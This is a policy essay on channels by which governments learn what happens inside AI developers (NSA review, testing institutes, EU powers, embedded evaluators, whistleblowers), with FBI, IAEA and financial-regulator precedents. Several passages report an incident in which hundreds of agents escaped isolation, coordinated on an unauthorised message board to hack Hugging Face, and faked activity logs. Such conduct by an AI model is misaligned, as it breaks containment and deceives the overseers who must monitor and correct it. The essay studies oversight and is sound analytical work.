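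The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework itself isn't classified, but the White House refused to publish it. 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies on 4 August and told them it would not cover open-weight models. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions this left open.

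The review depends on a planned release, which limits what it can reveal. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, starts using it internally, and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 June. If the government gets the full 30 days, it first sees the model on 2 May, after the company has used it for two months. An experimental model with no release date, like the one that did most of the Hugging Face hacking, might never be reviewed.

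The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

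### What the NSA has learned

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants more access than the order provides for. "We want access to all the models," he said on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased system.

NSA "access" to a model could mean using it through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for dangerous abilities. The agency was already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in foreign ones. A customer like this learns a lot about what a model can do, but much less about how the developer guards it or what the developer's own staff use it for.

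By December, the NSA was apparently doing much more than the published order describes. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article also describes private talks, beginning in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

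The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results. The NSA then published a warning and instructions for moving to safer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

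This episode is the best argument so far for voluntary sharing. The companies reported a dangerous capability early, to an agency with the expertise to understand it, and the public got a warning while there was still time to act. But the companies welcomed the NSA's guidance, and their own systems presumably depend on good encryption. We can't tell from this episode whether they would be as open about a failure that made them look careless.

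The companies also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly describes an administration that regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. This pressure probably gets the NSA more information than a purely voluntary scheme would. But no statute requires companies to share this information, so its flow depends on how a particular administration treats a particular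 company.

### The testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

Developers were sharing models with civilian testers well before the 2026 order. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public access to the results.

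Government testing of AI systems has produced useful discoveries. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. For this work, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to prototype safeguards, versions of models without some of their protections, and the internal reasoning of a monitoring system, none of which ordinary customers could see.

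A tester with this access can learn more about a safeguard than its developer knew. But the developer chooses which systems to submit, so a tester who finds a flaw in a chatbot's biological safeguards would not necessarily learn that agents elsewhere in the company are leaving each other messages.

The information may also stay with the testers. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) praised CAISI's published work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and asked that CAISI keep publishing such work where possible. If the reports were accurate, the NSA could still learn from CAISI's tests, but a state attorney general or a hospital's security chief could not.

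Britain relies on agreements too, since no British law requires developers to submit models to UK AISI. The institute has still been an important source of model access for other parts of the government. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through it. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose early access to American models and have no legal way to demand it.

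### The European power to demand information

The European Union can obtain information about a model without the developer's consent. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through the developer's software interface or other technical means, and can also request the source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

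Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses such access or supplies incorrect or misleading information. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have agreed to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on the risks of each covered model. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal demand or evaluation under these powers. The powers could still influence developers, who may answer an informal question more fully when they know a formal one could follow.

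The Commission's powers are better suited to obtaining some kinds of inside information than others. The Commission could ask OpenAI whether it followed its safety framework for a model on sale in Europe, and a false answer could lead to a fine. But a formal request has to state its purpose and specify the information wanted, so officials who had never heard of the agents' message board would have been unlikely to ask for its contents. It is doubtful that they could ask at all about a prototype that never reaches the European market.

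The AI Office also needs people who can interpret the answers. METR gives the office technical assistance and also works with UK AISI, so European and British officials can draw on some of the same expertise. Developers have access to it too, through a separate channel.

### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can look around a company without knowing in advance what to ask for. METR tried part of this idea with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

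In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company announced on 15 October that it had begun doing so. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), although it can require narrow redactions.

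According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but some of the evidence could help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

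OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An agreed scope makes the work manageable, but it also weakens the main advantage of having someone inside the company, because an assessor studying one subject may not be free to investigate something odd she notices in another.

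### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an outside group, had unusual access to Anthropic during an 11-week study, between August and October, of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's small team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models.

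METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Outsiders previously had only Anthropic's own summary. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better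 than "less than two".

The public statement wasn't false, but an official who read it could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. A legal penalty for false statements would not have prevented that mistake. To avoid it, she needed to see the actual number or hear from someone she trusted who had seen it.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a point relevant to the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. That is slow for a warning, though much faster than the two years it took for the GPT-4 test in India to become public.

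The study's weakness is that METR couldn't share most of the key evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government office that can keep it confidential. Unless evaluators are allowed to brief officials separately, a government gets the same redacted report as everyone else.

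### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

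Financial dependence is a smaller problem because METR relies on donations. But its research depends partly on the free access developers have given it to their models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

SE Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but the November review is evidence against the claim that it therefore provides no check. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the updated review. METR can embarrass a company into correcting a document. Nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should stop using a valuable model, because none of its published reviews has led to such a conflict.

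### Six days inside OpenAI

METR also studied a serious incident after it happened. Two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate and cooperated on things that none of them could have done alone.

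METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack on an unauthorised message board. This account was valuable because the reasons for agents' actions aren't always clear from logs of those actions. It also revealed the faked activity logs.

The three investigators had only six days. To read all 17,613 actions the agents took during the attack, each investigator would have had to read nearly a thousand a day. They also had no legal power to obtain anything that OpenAI chose not to show them, whereas Alabama's attorney general could issue a subpoena.

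They dealt mainly with the agents' conduct, and what managers had known came to light through the press. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the hack. Duball summarises company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the employees had taken the same concerns to an official in the spring, somebody might have asked OpenAI about its test environment before the agents left it.

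### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee can report any of the five kinds of information, including the kinds a company has least reason to share. She may lose her job, career or shares for doing so. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it.

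California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their directors about reports at least once a quarter.

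SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of the people who might notice a problem. It excludes contractors, as well as an engineer who sees agents exchanging messages while she is repairing a test server. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. This includes reports that a large developer has violated its own published safety framework, because SB 53 makes such violations illegal. The older law doesn't protect the engineer if what she saw was dangerous but legal.

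The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. If punished for reporting, they could complain to the Labor Department and eventually go to court to get their jobs and lost pay back. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

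| Who reports what | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| A safety manager reports a model that could help kill hundreds of people | Protected | Protected |
| A server engineer reports the same danger | Not protected unless the company broke a law | Protected |
| A contractor reports that outsiders could copy a model's weights | Not protected | Protected |
| A safety manager reports agents escaping a test, with no sign of catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |

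The EU's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use that channel, but European law would probably do little for her if her American employer dismissed her.

Even strong protection can't make employees a regular source of information. An engineer will report a danger only if she recognises it, believes that her managers are handling it badly, and decides that reporting it is worth the trouble. She may also be wrong, since she sees only part of the company. Her report is therefore more useful to officials if they can check it, for instance by asking an embedded evaluator to look or by sending a formal demand.

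### ARI's quarterly filings

ARI proposes more regular reporting on the subject METR studied, the use of AI to do AI research. Developers would send the government a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. These reports are modeled on the filings that companies listed on American stock exchanges make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposal would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

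ARI wants the reports to be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous research. Companies could include their own estimates, such as the hours of human work the AI had replaced, only as a supplement. They would also have to report how much of the AI's output people examined and whether those people had enough time and information to do it properly.

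A hypothetical example shows why the figures on human review matter. In one quarter, a developer's agents make 100,000 changes to its research code, and staff check 20% of them. In the next quarter, the agents make a million changes, and staff check 2%. Staff have checked 20,000 changes each quarter and may feel that nothing is different, but the number of unchecked changes has risen from 80,000 to 980,000. An official who saw both filings could ask what the company was doing about the increase.

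Under ARI's proposal, a developer could be penalised for making a knowingly false statement or failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. The filings would be exempt from public records requests, and the government would publish only combined reports and summaries of the safety material. These protections would partly resolve the conflict between candour and liability, although ARI also insists that compliance should not give a company immunity from lawsuits.

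The four-day rule lets the company decide when a change is material, which is a familiar weakness. Anthropic's researchers and METR had trouble agreeing on how to describe the speed-up even when they had the evidence. The quarterly figures are less open to interpretation, and ARI would let the government examine the company's records if a filing looked wrong. Filings on automated research might not mention a stolen password or a skipped safety review. Other parts of ARI's plan cover those, including prompt incident reports, government examiners and legal protection for whistleblowers.

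### The channels compared

The table describes what each channel could deliver if it worked as intended. "Consent" means the developer can legally refuse, even if the government would respond in ways that hurt the developer.

| Channel | Rests on | Unreleased models | Internal deployment | Near misses | Security failures | Departures from safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review under Order 14409 | Consent | Yes, shortly before release | Little | Little | Little | Little |
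| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Consent | Yes, if the developer submits them | Little | Little | Flaws in the systems tested | Little |
| European AI Office demands | Law | If bound for the European market | Partly | If officials know to ask | If officials know to ask | Yes, for covered models |
| Embedded evaluators | Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, subject to redaction |
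| SB 53 reports by companies | Law | Little | Summaries of catastrophic risk | Only some cases of deception | Only after death or injury | Little |
| Employees | Law protects some of them | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| ARI's quarterly filings | Proposed law | Partly | Yes, for AI research | Little | Little | Partly |

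## Whether enforcement bodies can learn to anticipate

Information from inside a developer is useful only if the officials who receive it know how to handle facts that don't yet prove anything. State attorneys general, who have led the response to AI incidents so far, mostly build cases about past events. Three older bodies show how hard it is to anticipate harm instead. After September 11, 2001, the US government told the FBI to prevent terrorist attacks as well as investigate them. After 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, began looking for secret activity as well as checking what governments had declared. In 2010, Congress created the Office of Financial Research to find dangers that bank regulators had missed.

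### The FBI before September 11

In the 1990s, the FBI was very good at solving terrorist crimes. Within days of the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993, agents identified part of the van that had carried the bomb. When the man who had rented the van returned to the rental office to try to get his $400 deposit back, they arrested him.

*Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, argues that these successful prosecutions had drawbacks. A trial has to prove the guilt of particular people, so prosecutors couldn't present everything they knew about possible accomplices. Nobody used the evidence to work out how terrorists generally entered the country or raised money. The convictions also gave politicians and the press the impression that the courts could handle the threat.

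The FBI generally judged its staff on arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions. An intelligence investigation could go on for years without producing any of these, and the commission found that such work was "not career-enhancing". The FBI also put a single field office in charge of each investigation. New York had the cases against Osama bin Laden, so the other 55 offices got no credit for working on them.

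In 1998, the FBI's leaders made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, the top priority and planned a corps of professional analysts. But in 2000, the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. By September 2001, it had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States.

### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo suggesting that bin Laden was sending students to American aviation colleges to prepare for attacks on civil aviation. Williams had noticed that several people under investigation in Arizona were studying to be pilots or aircraft engineers. He recommended that the FBI contact such colleges, ask other intelligence agencies what they knew, and consider seeking visa information on the students.

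The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) traces the memo through the FBI. The Phoenix office didn't enter it in the computer system until 27 July. On 30 July, an assistant at headquarters assigned it to an analyst, who thought it belonged to the bin Laden unit. An analyst there agreed to take it, and on 7 August the first analyst marked the task as closed, although nobody had done the research. The second analyst sent the memo to one colleague in a field office, who read it but didn't reply. The analyst meant to return to it, but she was busy with more urgent threats and hadn't done so by 11 September. No supervisor at headquarters read the memo. An agent on the bin Laden squad in New York read it and thought the theory was wrong.

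In 1996, the FBI hired 36 analysts to strengthen its work on international terrorism. By mid-2000, it had only ten analysts for broad questions about terrorism, and after July 2001 none of them worked on bin Laden. A CIA manager who came to help after the September 11 attacks said the FBI treated these analysts as "second class citizens". Agents could also block their reports. A New York supervisor stopped a proposed report on signs that al-Qaeda was planning an attack because he worried that the information might have to be disclosed in a prosecution. The analysts broke no rules, and the inspector general mainly blamed the system.

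Williams knew less than people often assume when they remember his memo as a missed warning of September 11. He called his idea a theory, marked the memo "routine" and expected to wait at least a couple of months for an answer. He was thinking of people who might learn where to hide a bomb on an aircraft, and he had no information about the hijackers. The inspector general couldn't say that better handling would have uncovered the plot. Headquarters had the memo for only six weeks before the attacks, which was very little time to test such a broad theory.

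### Mueller's reforms

Robert Mueller, who had become FBI director a week before the September 11 attacks, made preventing terrorism the first of ten priorities. He moved control of terrorism cases from the field offices to headquarters and ordered agents to follow up every lead. He also gave each field office a group to manage intelligence collection and analysis. By 2005, the FBI had twice as many counterterrorism posts as in 2000. Its budget grew from $3.81 billion in 2001 to $8.12 billion in 2012.

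The 9/11 Commission considered giving the work to a new agency but decided against it. *Organizing America's Defenses in the United States*, a later part of its report, explains that the FBI already had informants, offices and experience of collecting intelligence within the law, and that terrorism investigations quickly become criminal cases. But the Commission feared that field offices would drift back to ordinary crime once Mueller left, so it recommended a specialised national security workforce with its own training and rewards. In 2005, a presidential commission was blunter about the FBI's independence, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). That commission said the FBI was on its way to becoming an effective intelligence agency but would "never arrive if it insists on using only its own map".

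Congress later ordered a review of the reforms. Hoffman, Meese and Roemer (2015), in *The FBI*, found that the bureau shared information much better than it had a decade earlier, but they also concluded that the fear of drifting back had been justified. Many analysts now worked alongside agents in the field, where they mostly helped with cases and did little strategic analysis. No analyst had risen above deputy assistant director. In 2012, the FBI rated only 48% of its finished intelligence reports good or excellent on all four of its standards. Near the end of Mueller's time, it still listed arrests (25,186) and indictments (14,807) among its accomplishments.

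Hoffman and his colleagues also examined five well-known terrorism cases since 2008 and found that no FBI informant had alerted the bureau to the plotters in any of them. The investigation of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway, began with a tip from outside the FBI. Faisal Shahzad's car bomb in Times Square failed because he had built it badly.

The case of Nidal Hasan, an army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, shows the old habits most clearly. The FBI had known since December 2008 that he was writing to a radical cleric linked to al-Qaeda. A Senate inquiry found that investigators had asked only whether Hasan was engaged in terrorism, not whether he was becoming someone who might engage in it. A prosecutor would ask the first question, and at the time the answer was probably no.

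Five cases can't establish how often the FBI succeeds, and Hoffman and colleagues list many other plots that it stopped. They also don't claim that better analysis would have caught these five. Still, the change was incomplete after nearly 14 years, even though the FBI had a strong mandate and twice the money.

### Whether one agency can hold both cultures

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the FBI would never complete its shift from criminal investigation to intelligence work. *Richard Posner on Domestic Intelligence* (2006), a blog post, quotes his view that "a criminal-investigation culture and an intelligence culture don't mix". A crime happens at a known time and place, so detectives can focus their work and expect an arrest, whereas intelligence officers may search for a terrorist cell that doesn't exist.

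In *Remaking Domestic Intelligence*, Posner proposed a separate domestic intelligence agency like Canada's, with no law enforcement powers. It would not take staff from the FBI, which would keep its own intelligence work. He expected a merger of the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions to produce only a hybrid. The FBI replied in 2007 that combining intelligence and law enforcement was an advantage, because the people who collected information and those who might act on it could decide together whether to keep watching a suspect or move in.

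The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *Spying Blind*, counts 23 missed opportunities for the CIA and FBI to disrupt the September 11 plot. She blames organisational weaknesses that both agencies had not fixed in the 1990s, and she doubts that they will adapt in future. She is also sceptical that new agencies would solve the problem. She told Ortiz, in *Blame Game at the CIA*, that reform "tends to be long on structure, short on culture". She had noticed that the FBI's website listed analysts as support staff, along with secretaries and mechanics. She does not think the problem is limited to government. In *Implementing Change* (2011), she notes that nearly a third of the American businesses that existed in 1990 failed within four years.

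The Phoenix memo supports Posner's diagnosis better than his remedy. A separate agency might have had an analyst with time to test the memo's theory. But the theory came from an FBI agent's own investigations, so the agency would have depended on the FBI to share it, and the FBI barely circulated it internally.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) still opposes a separate agency, mainly because someone must stop plots inside the United States as well as learn about them. But the committee concedes, 25 years after the attacks, that the tension between the FBI's two jobs "may not be fully solvable".

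### The IAEA after Iraq's hidden programme

The IAEA's original system was much like a financial audit. Countries that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declared their nuclear material, and inspectors counted it, sealed it and watched it with cameras. The agency wanted to know quickly if a country diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. But a country could pass every inspection and still build a second set of facilities that it never declared.

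In the 1980s, Iraq hid work on a nuclear bomb from international inspectors. They regularly visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile learning to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the site and at places the inspectors had never visited. The inspectors found out how much they had missed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council let them go almost anywhere in the country and other governments told them where to look.

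In 1992, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. In 1997, it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each country can choose to adopt. Together with other reforms of the 1990s, the protocol changed the agency's work in four ways:

- Countries declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material.
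- Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.
- They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send these to laboratories, which can detect particles of enriched uranium far too small to see.
- Analysts compare the declarations with satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other countries.

The agency also began to evaluate each country as a whole, where before it had mainly checked whether the material at each facility matched the records. A team now asks whether a country's activities make sense together. If a country with no use for enriched uranium starts buying centrifuge parts, the team has something to investigate, even if the country's records are perfect.

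Inspectors had an early success in North Korea in 1992, when samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 2004, soon after South Korea adopted the protocol, it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. But an Iranian exile group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the agency learned about a suspected reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. Inspectors then took samples in both countries that contradicted each government's account, so the new methods have been better for testing leads than for finding them.

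They also can't make a country cooperate. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and announced it would leave the treaty. Syria never brought an Additional Protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. About 140 countries have one in force, but a government with something to hide has a reason to stay out.

Another dispute concerns intelligence from member states. Russia and others complained in the early 2010s that country-wide evaluations were too subjective and gave Western intelligence agencies too much influence over inspectors. Intelligence can also be false. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. An agency that only passed on the intelligence it received would have repeated the false claim, so the IAEA's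 own experts were as important as its new sources.

### The Office of Financial Research

The Office of Financial Research was new, so it had no old culture to overcome. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each American regulator watched its own kind of company, and nobody could see how losses at one firm would spread to the rest. Congress set up the office inside the Treasury to collect data on the whole system and analyse it for a council of regulators. Supporters compared it to a national weather service. It could subpoena data from financial companies after consulting their regulators, and from 2012 a levy on the largest companies funded it, so it didn't depend on Congress for an annual budget.

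Republicans in Congress objected that the office was too powerful, answered to almost nobody, and would create a store of secrets for hackers to steal. In 2011, the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb argued to a House committee that nobody can measure the risk of rare disasters reliably, and that official measurements would give banks the confidence to take more risk.

The office has done useful work. It helped create a worldwide system of 20-character codes that identify the parties to financial contracts, so that regulators can add up what one company owes under many names. It publishes an index of financial stress and data on hedge funds. Regulators had no regular data on one large market in short-term loans between financial firms, and the office investigated it. A pilot study in 2022 found that lenders had asked for no safety margin on more than 70% of the loans backed by US government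 bonds.

That was the kind of hidden weakness Congress wanted the office to find. But the office didn't issue a rule requiring regular data on these loans until 2024, 14 years after its creation. The market for US government bonds seized up in March 2020, and four months later the office's researchers published a helpful analysis of the hedge funds' role.

The office also struggled to get regulators to use its work. In 2013, it reported that large asset managers could spread financial trouble. The industry attacked the report, the Securities and Exchange Commission invited public criticism of it, and the council shifted its focus from individual managers to the industry's activities. The critics may have been right about the report's methods. But the office had no power to act on its findings, and regulators could ignore any they disliked.

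The office had few defenders when the politics changed. The levy kept its funding out of Congress's yearly budget process, but the department it belonged to could still cut its budget. In 2018, the Trump administration cut that budget by about a quarter and laid off around 40 people. In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to remove much of the office's funding through a budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in such a bill.

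### How the two cultures differ

The table describes each culture as it is meant to work.

| | Enforcement | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Enough to persuade a court | Enough to justify a particular decision |
| Unit of work | A case, which ends | A question, which stays open |
| What earns promotion | Convictions, settlements and fines | Assessments that prove accurate and useful |
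| Attitude to sharing | Keep evidence safe for trial | Give it to whoever can use it, while protecting sources |
| False alarms | An injustice to avoid | An expected cost, until people stop listening |

Real intelligence agencies often fall short of this, especially in sharing information. The House Intelligence Committee reports that some have recently been writing more reports that other agencies can't see.

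The difference in the standard of proof follows from the cost of mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, *M* the cost of failing to act when something is, and *p* the probability that something is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than *(1 − p)F*, which means that

*p > F / (F + M)*.

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If an unnecessary security check would cost an AI developer $1 million and a missed break-in would cost $50 million, the check is worthwhile when the probability of a break-in is above 1/51, or about 2%. The 60% estimate about Larkfield, the invented developer, would be too low for a conviction but far higher than needed to justify the check.

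An overseer still has to limit false alarms. The IAEA has traditionally designed its checks on nuclear material to have no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a thousand checks on honest facilities could produce 50 false alarms. The agency can tolerate this because an alarm leads first to a recount, and any accusation comes much later.

### What would carry over to AI

The most important difference for AI oversight may be whether staff organise their work around separate cases or continuing questions. OpenAI's staff treated the three warnings they had before the Hugging Face hack mostly as separate problems, much as the FBI had treated terrorist attacks as separate cases. Somebody whose job was to keep asking whether the company's agents could escape their tests would have had a reason to connect the warnings. A government office could assign a team to each such question, with a rule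 that nobody closes the question because one incident is over.

Lawsuits would make sharing difficult. An attorney general who is suing a developer has good reason to hold back evidence that a testing office needs, just as the New York supervisor did with the report on al-Qaeda. This problem and developers' fear of being sued over what they report are reasons to keep the analysts separate from the litigators, as Posner wanted. But the Office of Financial Research shows the danger of separating analysts from everybody who can act. The analysts would need a named official who had to answer their warnings in writing, even if only to disagree.

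Promotion incentives are harder to fix. Many state attorneys general are elected, and suing a famous company brings them publicity that quietly getting a password problem fixed does not. An AI office could record its analysts' forecasts, check them a year later and promote the people whose forecasts proved accurate. It would also need senior posts for analysts, which the FBI was slow to create. These steps are inexpensive, but the FBI's experience suggests that managers would have to insist on them for many years.

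In some ways an AI overseer would have an easier job than the FBI. It would watch perhaps ten companies that are easy to locate, rather than search a whole country for people in hiding. Unlike an FBI analyst investigating a suspected terrorist, it could also check a concern directly with the developer, which would often want to fix the flaw.

The comparison with the IAEA is less encouraging. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify, but a stolen copy of a model's weights leaves no similar physical trace. AI inspectors also have no threshold equivalent to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA also had more time to adapt. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and the physics of a bomb didn't change in that time. AI changes much faster. Six years before December 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which could write a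 passable essay but couldn't have broken into a server.

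## Why overseers fail to act on warnings they have

Even if an AI office hired good analysts and promoted them for accurate forecasts, somebody would still have to act on what they found. OpenAI's staff received a security alarm two weeks before the company's agents entered Hugging Face. The staff traced the alarm to the test and let the test continue. Military commanders, bank supervisors, securities investigators and nuclear inspectors have made similar mistakes, sometimes after years of warnings.

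### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of an ignored warning. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, including one that asked the consulate in Honolulu for the positions of ships in the harbour. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

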